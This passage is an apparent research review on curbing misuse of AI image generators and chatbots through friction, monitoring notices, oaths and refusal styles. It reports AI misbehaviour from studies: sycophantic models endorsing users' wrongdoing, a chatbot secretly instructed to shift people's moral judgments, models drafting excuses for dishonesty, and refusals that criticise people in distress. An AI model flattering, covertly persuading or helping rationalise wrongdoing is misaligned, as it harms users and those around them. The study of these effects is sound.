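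Some people do seem to have reconsidered. Users in the prompted group were 4.3% less likely than the control group to write a second flagged reply, and 12.9% less likely to write a fifth. But the same software triggered the prompt and counted the offensive replies, so users who had learned to evade it with asterisks could appear to have improved. Another result is harder to explain by evasion. When people outside the experiment responded to flagged replies, 2.9% of their responses to the prompted group were offensive, compared with 3.1% of their responses to the control group. The difference was small but statistically significant. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company funded the study.

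The prompt also had some effect on repeat offenders. Users who eventually saw five or more prompts cancelled 11% of their replies at the first prompt, the same rate as users who saw only one.

An AI company copying this design would need to consider how users could use the "edit" button to get past its filter. On Twitter, someone who disguises an insult still posts only one rude reply, but the student could reword the request and end up with the picture.

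### Why people stop noticing

On both platforms, the effect faded with repetition. Among Facebook users who saw the message at least ten times, the cancellation rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first and tenth viewings, levelling off at around the fifth. Psychologists use the term habituation for a response that weakens with repetition. According to one theory, the brain builds a mental model of a warning the first time it appears, compares later warnings with that model, and pays less attention when they match.

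In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues showed people security warnings on each day of a working week while scanning their brains and tracking their eyes. Attention to the warnings fell within each session and from day to day. It partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

They then ran a three-week field experiment to see whether behavior changed too. Each weekday, 102 students chose three apps from an online store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. The students didn't know that the store belonged to the researchers. Before each installation, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data.

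Students whose notices always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. For students whose notices kept changing in appearance, the rate fell from 87% to 76%. The researchers' statistical model makes it possible to estimate how quickly the effect wore off. With the unchanging notice, each warning multiplied the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 0.973, and with the changing one by about 0.988:

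warnings needed to halve the odds = ln 2 / 0.027 ≈ 26 (unchanging)

warnings needed to halve the odds = ln 2 / 0.012 ≈ 58 (changing)

These figures leave out the partial recovery after a day's rest, which was also visible in the students' behavior.

In three experiments, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) found that people who get used to ignoring ordinary notifications carry the habit over to security warnings that resemble them, even warnings they have never seen. The habit carried over less when the warning looked different or required a different response. A consent message that looks like a request to accept cookies would therefore be a poor choice. Some designs briefly disable the risky option so that people look at the important information first. *Your Attention Please*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, tested this approach on security messages.

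Habituation may matter less for misuse than for computer security if a product interrupts only suspicious requests. In the Twitter experiment, 63% of users wrote just one qualifying reply in six weeks. Habituation would matter more for heavy misusers, such as the DALL·E users who reported tens of warnings in as many minutes. The students in Vance and colleagues' study had good reason to obey the notices, since they could lose their course credit if they installed too many risky apps. When they ignored a notice, it was probably mostly through inattention. A red background or an animation can win back a user's attention, but it doesn't give someone who has read the warning and still wants the picture a reason to stop.

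### Typed reasons

Asking users to explain a request could deter them or help them rationalize it. The student might start typing, realize there is no decent reason for undressing a classmate and give up. Or he might write "it's a joke between friends" and find the excuse more convincing once he has put it into words.

Research on unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions suggests that asking people to type their reasons can improve their behavior. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a pilot trial in which the prescribing software reminded doctors of the guidelines and asked them to type a justification. The answer went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If a doctor left the box empty, the record showed "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A doctor who cancelled the prescription didn't have to write anything.

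The pilot found no significant effect, but its margin of error was too wide to rule out a large one. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review, reports that in a larger trial using the same methods, inappropriate prescribing fell 7 percentage points more in the intervention group than in the comparison group. Doctors in these trials knew that colleagues might read what they wrote, so the result doesn't show that typing a reason works when no one else can read it.

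In other medical systems, giving a reason has become a formality. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied alerts about dangerous drug combinations at primary care practices near Boston. Prescribers had to pick a reason from a list to override an alert. In 121 cases where the override was medically acceptable and the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, records showed monitoring in only 43 (35.5%). The study deliberately sampled the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the rate for all prescribers may be higher.

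Asking users to type a reason instead of choosing one doesn't guarantee a serious answer. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that staff at two Saudi hospitals typed something in 13,461 cases, and 68% of the entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode.

A blank or careless answer doesn't prove that someone has a bad motive, though. Slight and colleagues reviewed 80 overrides where the prescriber had chosen "other" and explained nothing, and for 70 of them they found a possible reason in the patient's notes. An AI company that treated every such answer as a sign of misuse would suspect many people who were only in a hurry.

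The difference between the antibiotic trial and the other systems may be due partly to the audience and partly to the number of alerts. *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*, a 2007 paper by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, proposed "audited" dialogs as a way to supply an audience. The dialogs warned email users that their answers would go to auditors, who could restrict anyone whose answers weren't justified. This adds the fear of being watched, so friction alone wouldn't explain any improvement.

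None of these studies measured whether writing a reason made people believe it. The concern that it might comes from neutralization theory and from von Hippel and Trivers's idea that people can rehearse a lie until they believe it. It seems most serious for repeated requests, where a user would practice the same excuse each time. A list of acceptable reasons could be worse than an empty box, because careless users who hadn't thought of an excuse would find one there.

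A narrower question would probably be safer than "Why do you want this?" If the image generator displays "Has the person in this photo agreed to this edit?", the student has to tell a specific lie to continue. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated less when they had to spell out the dishonest instruction than when they could set a vague goal. The answer still shouldn't unlock a forbidden image, because a determined offender will lie at once and a typed reason would give users another place to enter a pretext.

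### Friction against over-reliance

Recent experiments with friction in chatbots are mostly about a different problem, how to stop people from accepting AI answers without thinking. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people do short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words, and another showed its answer only while the user held down four keys at once. Compared with an ordinary chatbot, all six made the work longer and harder but also made people feel that the text was more their own.

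Those results don't carry over easily to misuse, because Chen and Gero wanted people to stay involved in the task, whereas a company trying to prevent harm wants some people to abandon it. The 20-word minimum might even help a fraudster, who would have to describe the scam more fully and so could get a better email. Chen and Gero rejected long waits because the waits might feel punitive, but noted that such delays may suit products that aim to discourage use.

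*Who Thinks First?* (2026), a study of over-reliance, compares a chatbot that unlocks its features as people work on a task with one that unlocks them after a similar delay, however little they have done. A similar design would be useful for research on misuse. A company with an image generator could test it on ambiguous edits to photos of people, randomly assigning users to wait 20 seconds at a blank screen, spend about the same time answering a question about consent, or continue immediately. Comparing the first and third groups would show the effect of delay, and comparing the first and second would show whether the question adds anything. The company would also need to check what users asked for later, since a drop in completed edits might include many harmless ones.

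### Friction along a misuser's path

Friction can also be added outside the AI product. In marketing, companies map a customer's steps to find and remove obstacles. In *What is the 'perverse customer journey'*, Henry Ajder, an adviser on generative AI, suggests mapping a misuser's steps to add obstacles. His example is someone who wants to fake a politician's voice. The table applies his steps to the student. The search, payment and watermarking measures are Ajder's suggestions, and the others are illustrations.

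| Step | Who could add friction | Possible friction |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tool | Search engines, app stores, advertisers | Lower search rankings for undressing apps |
| Make the image | AI companies, payment firms, cloud providers | No card payments for undressing apps; a limit on repeated attempts |
| Publish it | Social networks, messaging apps | A watermark; a prompt to reconsider before sending |

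Ajder argues that several obstacles can reinforce each other. If each of three steps stopped 20% of the people who reached it, 51% would get through all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The real effect would probably be smaller, because people who get past the first obstacle tend to be more determined. For example, if the steps stopped 20%, 10% and 5%, 68% would get through. Ajder's article is an opinion piece, and he doesn't test any of these measures in it.

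The Facebook and Twitter experiments both concern the last step. Friction there comes too late to stop someone from making a picture, but it could still prevent much of the harm, since all ten of the Australian perpetrators shared what they had made. On X (formerly Twitter), people can make and publish an image at almost the same time, because they ask Grok for images in public replies to other people's posts. X could block requests to undress someone and test a prompt to reconsider on ambiguous requests, using random assignment as in the 2021 experiment. It would need to count reworded requests as well as cancelled ones.

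## Identity cues and notices of monitoring

The doctors who typed a reason for prescribing an antibiotic knew a colleague might read it. An AI product can similarly suggest to users that someone may be watching, by showing them their own name, telling them somebody may check their requests, or asking them to promise something. It can also find out who they are. The table shows how each measure might look to the student with a classmate's photo.

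| Measure | What the student might see | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder of identity | His own name and picture beside the upload button | He remembers that the request leads back to him |
| Notice of monitoring | "We check image requests, and staff may review them" | He expects a higher chance of getting caught |
| Honesty pledge | "I promise to edit only photos of people who have agreed" | Going ahead now means breaking his word |
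| Identity verification | A demand for an identity document before editing opens | The company can penalize the right person and keep him out |

Reminders of identity and notices of monitoring are identity cues. They affect only what the user is thinking about, while verification gives the company information about the user. A student with a throwaway email address can return minutes after a ban, however stern the notice was, but returning is harder if the company has seen his passport.

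Any of these measures could work through deterrence, because people respond to the chance of getting caught, and also through accountability, the expectation of having to explain yourself to somebody. Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2015) distinguish the two in *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*. Deterrence relies on people weighing the gain against the penalty, while accountability can restrain them even when no penalty will follow, because they want to keep a good opinion of themselves and the approval of others.

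If a notice works by deterrence, it will stop working once users learn that nobody gets banned. If it works by accountability, users have to imagine someone asking "why did you make this?", and they may not see software as someone they have to answer to. An excuse like "it was a joke between friends" may also satisfy the imagined questioner, so accountability should work best against excuses that sound bad when spoken aloud.

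### Names and logs in a records system

Vance, Lowry and Eggett tested interface features for a university's student records system. Staff need wide access to do their jobs, so the software can't simply block a clerk who opens a record out of nosiness. Image generators have a similar problem with ordinary edits to photos of people.

The researchers invited 1,190 users of the system, and 318 completed the survey. Each read a story about an employee who broke the privacy policy. In one, Ethan looks up a student he knows because he is curious about how the student is doing. In another, Karen checks a student's grades because the student's father, a friend of hers, is worried. Participants then saw four mock-ups of the login screen with random combinations of features. For each one, they rated how likely they would be to do the same as the employee and how accountable they would feel.

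| Feature | Average rise in felt accountability (scale from 3 to 21) |
|---|---|
| A log showing that the system records activity | 1.21 |
| Signs that someone evaluates users' activity | 1.12 |
| The user's own photo, name, employee number and job | 0.79 |
| Other users who are logged in | 0.32 |

Each extra point of accountability went with a fall of 0.187 in the intention to break the policy, on a scale from 0 to 10. For all four features together, the effect through accountability is therefore:

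(1.21 + 1.12 + 0.79 + 0.32) × 0.187 = 0.64

Vance and colleagues call the effect of accountability very large, at about six percentage points off the stated chance of breaking the rule. They got that figure by multiplying 0.187 by 32 points, the whole range of changes they recorded, but the four features together produced only about a ninth of that range.

The log, the signs of evaluation and the list of users seem to have lowered intentions by more than accountability explains. The paper's table labels their effects as fully explained by accountability, but by the paper's definition, its confidence intervals imply that they are not. Fear of a penalty could account for the rest. The survey can't separate the two mechanisms well, because one of its three questions about accountability was whether management would hold the person accountable, and an employee could agree out of a sense of duty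 or fear for their job.

The study measured intentions in imagined cases. Each participant compared four mock-ups with labels identifying their features, so many could probably guess which answers the researchers hoped for. The participants were also employees whose managers already knew their names. Someone using an image generator at home has less reason to think anybody will ask for an explanation.

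### Banners for hackers

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) measured how hackers behaved on computers set up for them to break into. Once inside, some intruders saw a banner and others didn't. According to CrimeSolutions, the banner said that unauthorized use was prohibited and could lead to penalties, that the system monitored its users, and that the institution might give evidence of crimes to the police.

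The researchers recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in one experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in another. The banner shortened intruders' visits but didn't make them leave immediately or come back less often. Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when offenders continue but limit their exposure. A shorter visit may reduce the damage when someone breaks into a computer to steal files, but it does little to protect the classmate, because the student needs only one picture.

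The banner combined a legal threat with a notice of monitoring. A later trial on 660 computers tested the notice alone, which told intruders that the system was under continuous surveillance and recorded everything they did. Computers with the notice averaged 4.48 intrusions and those without it 4.44. START's *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers' Active Engagement* (2015) stresses a more hopeful result. Among intruders who had typed no commands on their first visit, 38% of those who saw the notice typed some on their second, compared with 47% of those who didn't.

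However, among intruders who had typed commands the first time, the figures were 67% with the notice and 63% without. The notice may also have influenced who typed commands on the first visit, so the two subgroups may differ in other ways despite random assignment. CrimeSolutions rates these banners "Ineffective" after reviewing three trials, though it gave its top rating to warnings on pornography sites.

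The intruders had already broken in when they saw the banner, and many probably thought nobody could trace them, while the men on GetFit had only clicked on an advertisement. A notice of monitoring therefore seems more promising for users who are still undecided than for people who have already worked to get around a filter. What the notice implies may also matter. CrimeSolutions rates a banner telling intruders that an administrator looks after the system as "Promising", based on one study. An administrator might respond to the intrusion, whereas being recorded is less worrying if nobody reads the recording.

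### Pictures of eyes

Some researchers have tried to make people feel watched when no one is watching. In a university tea room, people put more money in an honesty box when the pictures above it showed eyes than when they showed flowers. If this also worked on a screen, a designer could add a picture of eyes beside the prompt box with almost no effort.

Pooled results don't settle whether it works. BPS, the British Psychological Society, summarizes two meta-analyses of generosity, one of 26 experiments with 2,700 people and one of 27 experiments with nearly 20,000. Neither found an effect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, pooled 91 articles on all kinds of behavior and found a small effect, with a log odds ratio of 0.231. If half of people would normally follow a rule, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 56%:

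e^0.231 = 1.26, and 1.26 / (1 + 1.26) = 0.56

Images of eyes may be better at discouraging bad behavior than at encouraging generosity. A pooled analysis of 15 experiments with 2,035 participants estimated that they reduced antisocial behavior by 35%. That effect would be more relevant to misuse, but the literature is small, and successful experiments are easier to publish. *No effect of 'watching eyes'* found that 355 people playing a money-sharing game gave no more when they saw eyes. They also gave no more when other people could see their choices, even though they felt observed, so the game may have been a poor test of the effect.

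Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, defends the tea room experiment, which he helped to run. He argues that failed replications with different designs don't refute the field studies, and says his group has no unpublished failures. The defence is fair, but it doesn't help an AI company much, since a chatbot at home has even less in common with a shared tea room than a laboratory does. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* tested such cues on people at their own computers and found no effect on giving. A company that actually reviews requests would do better to say so in words than to rely on such cues.

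### Signatures and oaths

In 2012, Shu, Mazar and three colleagues reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a statement of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. Their evidence was two small laboratory studies and a field experiment with an insurance form. *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), by the same five researchers and two others, reported no effect in five related experiments and a larger repeat of one of the original studies. Data Colada, a blog that scrutinizes behavioral research, then published evidence of fraud in the field experiment's data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

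Interface designers should therefore not expect moving a checkbox to the top of a form to help. But everyone in the comparison signed something, so it tested only the position of the signature and doesn't show that a promise is useless.

In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) compared people who took an honesty oath with people who didn't. An earlier version of the paper, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, reports that 21,506 people in the UK and the US played a tax game for real money after taking one of 21 oaths or none. Ten oaths significantly improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no detectable effect.

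The best oath's 8.5-point improvement nearly halved evasion, so people without an oath evaded a little under a fifth of the time. The same oath would reduce evasion by fewer points where fewer people cheat. The best result out of 21 also usually reflects some luck, so a company that copied the oath should expect a smaller gain. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best, just as people who ranked warnings about CSAM misjudged which would get the most clicks.

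Tax evasion in a game is the kind of everyday offence that offenders excuse, and a promise makes some of those excuses harder to use. A student who has just promised to edit only photos of people who agreed to it can't easily tell himself that he never thought about consent, but he can still decide that a promise to a machine doesn't count. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) cites research by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated more when dealing with a machine than with a person, even if the machine had human features.

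Dishonesty research as a whole should also be read with caution. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, analyzed 286 test results from 99 articles, nearly all of them from studies of cheating games. He estimated that only 38% of the significant results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly (confidence interval 26% to 49%). In one well-known experiment, participants who had been thinking about moral rules claimed 1.45 fewer correct answers than other participants, but in the pooled results of 19 repeats, they claimed 0.11 more. The articles Bartoš analyzed all appeared before 2019. The oath trial is more trustworthy because it is newer and far larger than most of the studies in them.

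### Human and machine auditors

Users who read that a company checks their requests may wonder who does the checking. Protte and Mir Djawadi tested whether cheating depends on who checks. At a German university, 170 students each drew a numbered card in private and reported the number on a computer. One student per session won €15 times the number reported. Almost all the cards were twos, so the researchers could tell who had lied, which isn't possible in most die-roll experiments.

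Either the experimenter or a computer program then checked the winner's report. The chance of a check was a tenth of the reported number, and larger lies were more likely to bring a penalty. The two steps combine neatly:

P(penalty) = (reported / 10) × (reported − drawn) / reported = (reported − drawn) / 10

A winner who drew a two and reported a six therefore had a 40% chance of having the prize cut to €15. On average, lying paid €60 (0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15), compared with €30 for telling the truth. Half the groups knew these rules. The others knew only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check the card and reduce the prize.

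| Auditor | Honest | Lied a little | Lied as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, known rules | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Machine, known rules | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| Person, hidden rules | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Machine, hidden rules | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

The share of students who lied at all didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.435). Among the liars, those facing a machine with hidden rules told bigger lies than those facing a person with hidden rules (p = 0.044), and much bigger lies than those facing a machine with known rules. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that people who can't estimate the risk of each lie either lie as much as possible or not at all. Fear of losing face in front of a person may also have restrained some students, which would be an effect of accountability.

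The comparison of hidden rules rests on 17 liars in one group and 22 in the other, from two sessions each, so an unusual session could have produced much of the difference. The result is still relevant to the notices AI companies use, because "automated systems may review your content" describes a machine with hidden rules. If the finding holds, such a notice wouldn't increase the number of misusers, but those it didn't deter might go further. A notice that described the checks in general terms and mentioned that staff look at serious cases might work better. Disclosing a filter's exact rules, however, could help users get around them.

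### Telling writers about an AI detector

In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tested a notice inside a writing tool with a chatbot. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work, and Tabach assigned them alternately to see the notice or not. Twelve read that an AI detection tool would analyze their text and that the study would record the score, and nine saw no notice.

The notice barely changed how much of the chatbot's text people submitted. On a scale where 1 means a direct copy of a chatbot reply, the typical score was 0.953 with the notice and 0.978 without it. People who saw the notice spent longer on each piece, an average of 693 seconds compared with 571, and exchanged more messages with the chatbot.

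Tabach then asked 251 judges to compare pairs of texts and pick the one a human had written. In 1,999 comparisons, they chose the warned writer's text 54.13% of the time. Tabach treats this as clearly better than chance, but the comparisons weren't independent because the judges saw the same 41 texts repeatedly. One warned writer had ignored the chatbot and written both texts alone. Without that writer, the figure falls to 52.11%, which by a rough calculation is no longer clearly different from chance.

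Using the chatbot was allowed, and a high score had no consequences, so the study provides little evidence about whether a notice stops cheating. Tabach cites two studies of forbidden behavior, both involving plagiarism software. At one medical school, plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% over successive year groups after the school introduced the software together with penalties. At the University of Botswana, it fell from 20.5% to 16.2% after the university warned that it would use such software. Neither result comes from a randomized trial, but deterrence theory would predict this difference if students fear the penalty more than the software.

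### Verified access and reports to the police

AI companies increasingly ask some users to prove who they are. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity and run into fewer blocks on defensive work that resembles hacking. Anyone can type "I'm a security researcher" as a pretext, but a user who makes a false claim under a verified name can lose their account, their reputation or more.

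Verifying someone's identity can't show what they intend. Vance and colleagues mention Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who leaked American government secrets from systems they had permission to use. Their employers knew who they were. Identifying people also does little to stop those who think they are in the right, whether or not others agree.

Companies sometimes pass what they find to the authorities. American law requires online providers to report apparent CSAM on their services to a national clearing house, which forwards reports to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers may refer a conversation to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. The student's picture of an adult classmate might meet neither test. A notice that threatened to call the police over every forbidden request would therefore be false, and users would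 eventually realize that nothing happened.

### What X changed in January 2026

X first responded to the outcry over Grok's images by limiting image generation to paying subscribers. This added a price and a weak form of identification, since a payment card can usually be traced to a person. Within about a week, X said it had also stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users, including subscribers. A block like this does not depend on the user's conscience or fear of exposure.

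AI Forensics' count of Grok's images dates from around New Year, before either change, so it can serve only as a baseline. A later count using the same method could show whether such images became rarer, but not which measure was responsible, because the paywall, the block, the press coverage and the threat of regulation all came within a few weeks. The fashion for asking Grok to undress people might also have faded without any of them. Comparing countries or types of request that the block covered with those it didn't would give a better estimate of the block's effect. The Google study made this kind of comparison for its search box.

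The episode gives a reason to doubt that being identifiable is enough to deter people, since many had made these requests from public accounts. Reminding them of their own names would have given them no new information. Many of them may have enjoyed the audience, as Louis did when his friends admired his fakes.

### Legitimate and private use

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, violent partners and sexual worries, and they may stop if they think somebody is reading. A company can easily overlook this because its logs don't contain the questions people decided not to ask. In Tabach's experiment, several of the warned writers gave up on the chatbot entirely, although they were allowed to use it, and none of the unwarned writers did. This is a small sign of the effect, but with so few people it could be chance.

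Monitoring can also provoke the behavior it is meant to prevent. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite research showing that people resent surveillance by algorithms more than surveillance by humans. They also cite a study of a ride-hailing platform where tighter algorithmic control led drivers to treat customers worse. Unlike those drivers, who could hardly avoid the monitoring without giving up their income, a chatbot user can just leave.

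One reply is that the companies already check conversations, so a notice only tells users the truth. That is a good reason to disclose the monitoring, but it doesn't answer the objection to the monitoring itself or make the notice harmless. A notice convincing enough to worry the student will also worry a woman who wants to ask about leaving her husband. The message to high-risk players on Pigg Party didn't reduce how often they used the app, but it warned them about trouble with other players and didn't say anyone would read their chats.

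A company can limit the damage from a monitoring notice by showing it where the risk is, for example when someone uploads a photo of a person for editing, and leaving it out of ordinary conversations. The company can also say what leads a human to look at a request and how long it keeps the record. Those it most needs to avoid frightening include people worried about their own sexual interest in children. Some callers to Stop It Now already feared they were on a watch list, and a man who reads that staff may report him could decide not to tell a chatbot that he wants to stop. For him, the notice should include a link to an anonymous service such as ReDirection, where the company does not log what he says.

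## How the model's reply affects the user

An AI model can respond to the particular excuse a user has typed, whereas a monitoring notice is the same for everyone. The reThink chatbot on Pornhub couldn't do this because its makers had scripted every reply. Responding to excuses can do harm as well as good. If the employee with the family dinner tells a chatbot "they haven't paid me for overtime in years", the chatbot can turn the complaint into a persuasive reason to claim the money, or it can point out that unpaid overtime doesn't make the receipt true.

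### Writing the user's excuse

An employee who asks a model for a short note explaining why a family dinner was really a client meeting would get a better excuse than they started with. The reply would be a few polite sentences. Most safety tests check whether a model refuses openly dangerous requests, and this one looks harmless by comparison.

*Beyond Overt Harm* (Miller, Meservy and Hart, 2026) presents a benchmark, or standard test, for requests of this kind. It builds on Sykes and Matza's theory and combines 12 neutralization techniques, 20 workplace scenarios and five output formats, for 1,200 cases per model. Each case has two turns, so the benchmark also tests how a model responds when the user writes back after its first reply. Another 40 scenarios contain ethical requests, to check that models still help with those.

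The eight leading models tested varied substantially in how well they resisted, although the paper's abstract gives no scores for individual models. Some models refused at first but gave way later. Models also resisted certain techniques less well, particularly those in moral language. Appeal to higher loyalties is a likely example, since an employee who wants to hide a mistake "to protect the team" sounds more like someone with a dilemma than like a cheat. Such excuses may persuade users as well as models because they draw on values people really hold.

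The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on another test of ethically dubious requests, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a moral duty, such as the duty to be honest. Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused, with little reflection on whether they were right. How much help an employee gets with an excuse therefore depends heavily on which product they use.

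Both tests measure what models write, not whether people who get a justification go on to cheat. One employee may want the text only as a pretext to show a manager, without believing it. For another, it could turn a vague feeling of being owed something into a firm belief. To find out how often this happens, researchers could let a random half of the participants in a cheating game ask a chatbot for a justification before they report their results.

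### Flattery

A model can also strengthen an excuse without being asked for one. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers had been voted in the wrong by readers. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these. Another set of statements described harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto new work. When the models took a clear position on these, they supported the act 47% of the time.

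Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to compare the effects of flattering replies with those of replies that didn't take the user's side.

| Participants | What they did | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read one reply | 62% higher with flattery | 28% lower |
| 801 | The same, with the reply labeled as coming from a person or an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
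| 800 | Discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The chats about real conflicts are the most relevant, and they had the smallest effects, about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. People probably had firmer views about their own quarrels than about imaginary ones. Neither the tone (warm or machine-like) nor the label made a significant difference to these judgments.

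None of the experiments had a group that got no reply, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much comes from the other replies making them less sure. If the second effect is large, a model that disagrees with users can weaken their excuses.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper suggests one way flattery might affect users. The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This resembles the version of "denial of the victim" in which the offender is hardly aware that a victim exists. A student who complains to a flattering chatbot that a classmate humiliated him might get a long reply about his feelings that never mentions the classmate's.

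The claim that flattery makes harmful requests more likely is an inference, because the conflicts were ordinary quarrels and participants only reported what they intended to do. Participants also trusted the flattering model more, rated its replies higher and were more willing to use it again. People's ratings of a reply are therefore a poor guide to whether it does them good, which is also a problem for research on refusals.

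### Moral judgments two weeks later

A chatbot's influence on moral views may outlast the conversation. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above the midpoint of five, and for strictness if it was below.

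| The chatbot argued for | Before | Just after | After 14 to 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Participants hardly changed their ratings of the acts they discussed with the neutral chatbot. They found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they didn't notice that one was trying to persuade them.

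Some of this change might have happened without any persuasion. People's ratings vary a little from day to day, so an unusually high or low rating tends to be followed by one closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, which is the direction ratings would drift anyway. The neutral acts are a weak check on this because their average rating started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled the problem out, but choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have been more convincing.

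The participants were also judging strangers and had nothing to gain from a lenient answer. Their views on how severely to punish the acts didn't change consistently. The experiment is early evidence that a model can move moral judgments in either direction, but it doesn't show that anyone behaved differently.

### Five ways to refuse

A model that won't make the picture of the classmate still has to reply somehow. The examples below are illustrations.

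| Reply | What the student might read |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't make this image." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't make this image. The person in it hasn't agreed to a sexual picture." |
| Moral criticism | "This request is abusive, and you should be ashamed of it." |
| Partial compliance | General information about how photo editing works, without the picture |
| Redirection | "I can't make this image. If you two have fallen out, I can help you work out what to say to her." |

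Neutralization theory suggests how each reply might affect the student. A flat refusal doesn't address his excuse. Giving a reason can counter the excuse if the reason is about the classmate. If the reason is only that company policy forbids the picture, he can decide that the company is prudish or protecting itself, which the theory calls "condemnation of the condemners". Moral criticism contradicts the excuse but may make him defiant. Redirection gives him something else to do, which helps only if he wanted something other than the picture.

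Researchers have mostly tested how much people like these replies. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 Americans eight requests each, for 3,840 ratings. Every request sounded neutral but came with a motive for the participant to imagine. A request for classic jokes, for example, could be for a coffee-table book or for offending a group of people. Participants then read a prepared reply and rated how helpful, frustrating or appropriate it was.

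People rated full compliance highest, even when their assigned motive was malicious, and flat refusals lowest. Compared with full compliance, partial compliance lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explanations and redirection fell in between. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarizes earlier user studies that also found a general preference for refusals with explanations and alternatives.

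Zheng and colleagues conclude that the user's motive had a negligible effect. This is true of the ratings overall, but participants assigned a malicious motive reacted more negatively to a refusal than those assigned a benign one. Participants were also only playing a role, and the researchers couldn't check how well they kept to it. Someone who really wants to hurt a classmate may be much angrier about a refusal than someone paid to imagine it.

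You also can't tell from the ratings which reply prevents harm. A reply that leaves a misuser satisfied may have persuaded them to drop the idea or encouraged them to ask for more. A company that chose replies by these ratings alone would comply with every request, because people liked compliance best.

Another problem is that the partial replies in this experiment were deliberately vague, with no mention that the model was withholding anything. Zheng and colleagues call the result "an illusion of compliance". Users who don't realize the model has refused may assume their question was unclear and ask again in more detail. A model could instead give general information and state what it is leaving out, but the experiment didn't test whether people would like that version as much.

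Partial compliance also suits some requests better than others. If someone asks how scammers imitate banks, a model can usefully describe the warning signs without writing a ready-to-send scam email, but it can't safely fulfill any part of a request for a nude picture of a classmate.

### How models refuse now

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models turned down 77% of the requests in a written reply. They gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, in 70% of these refusals and no reason in 23%. They referred to the company's rules in only 6%.

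Models often described the request itself as wrong and seldom softened the refusal. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. However, 55% of refusals offered to help with something else, and 39% gave some safe information or help.

Li and colleagues are right to worry about replies to people in distress. About 40% of refusals in the suicide and self-harm category criticized the request, although people in that situation often feel ashamed already. The researchers also worry that responding to violent or sexual requests by suggesting the user needs psychological help can come across as an insult.

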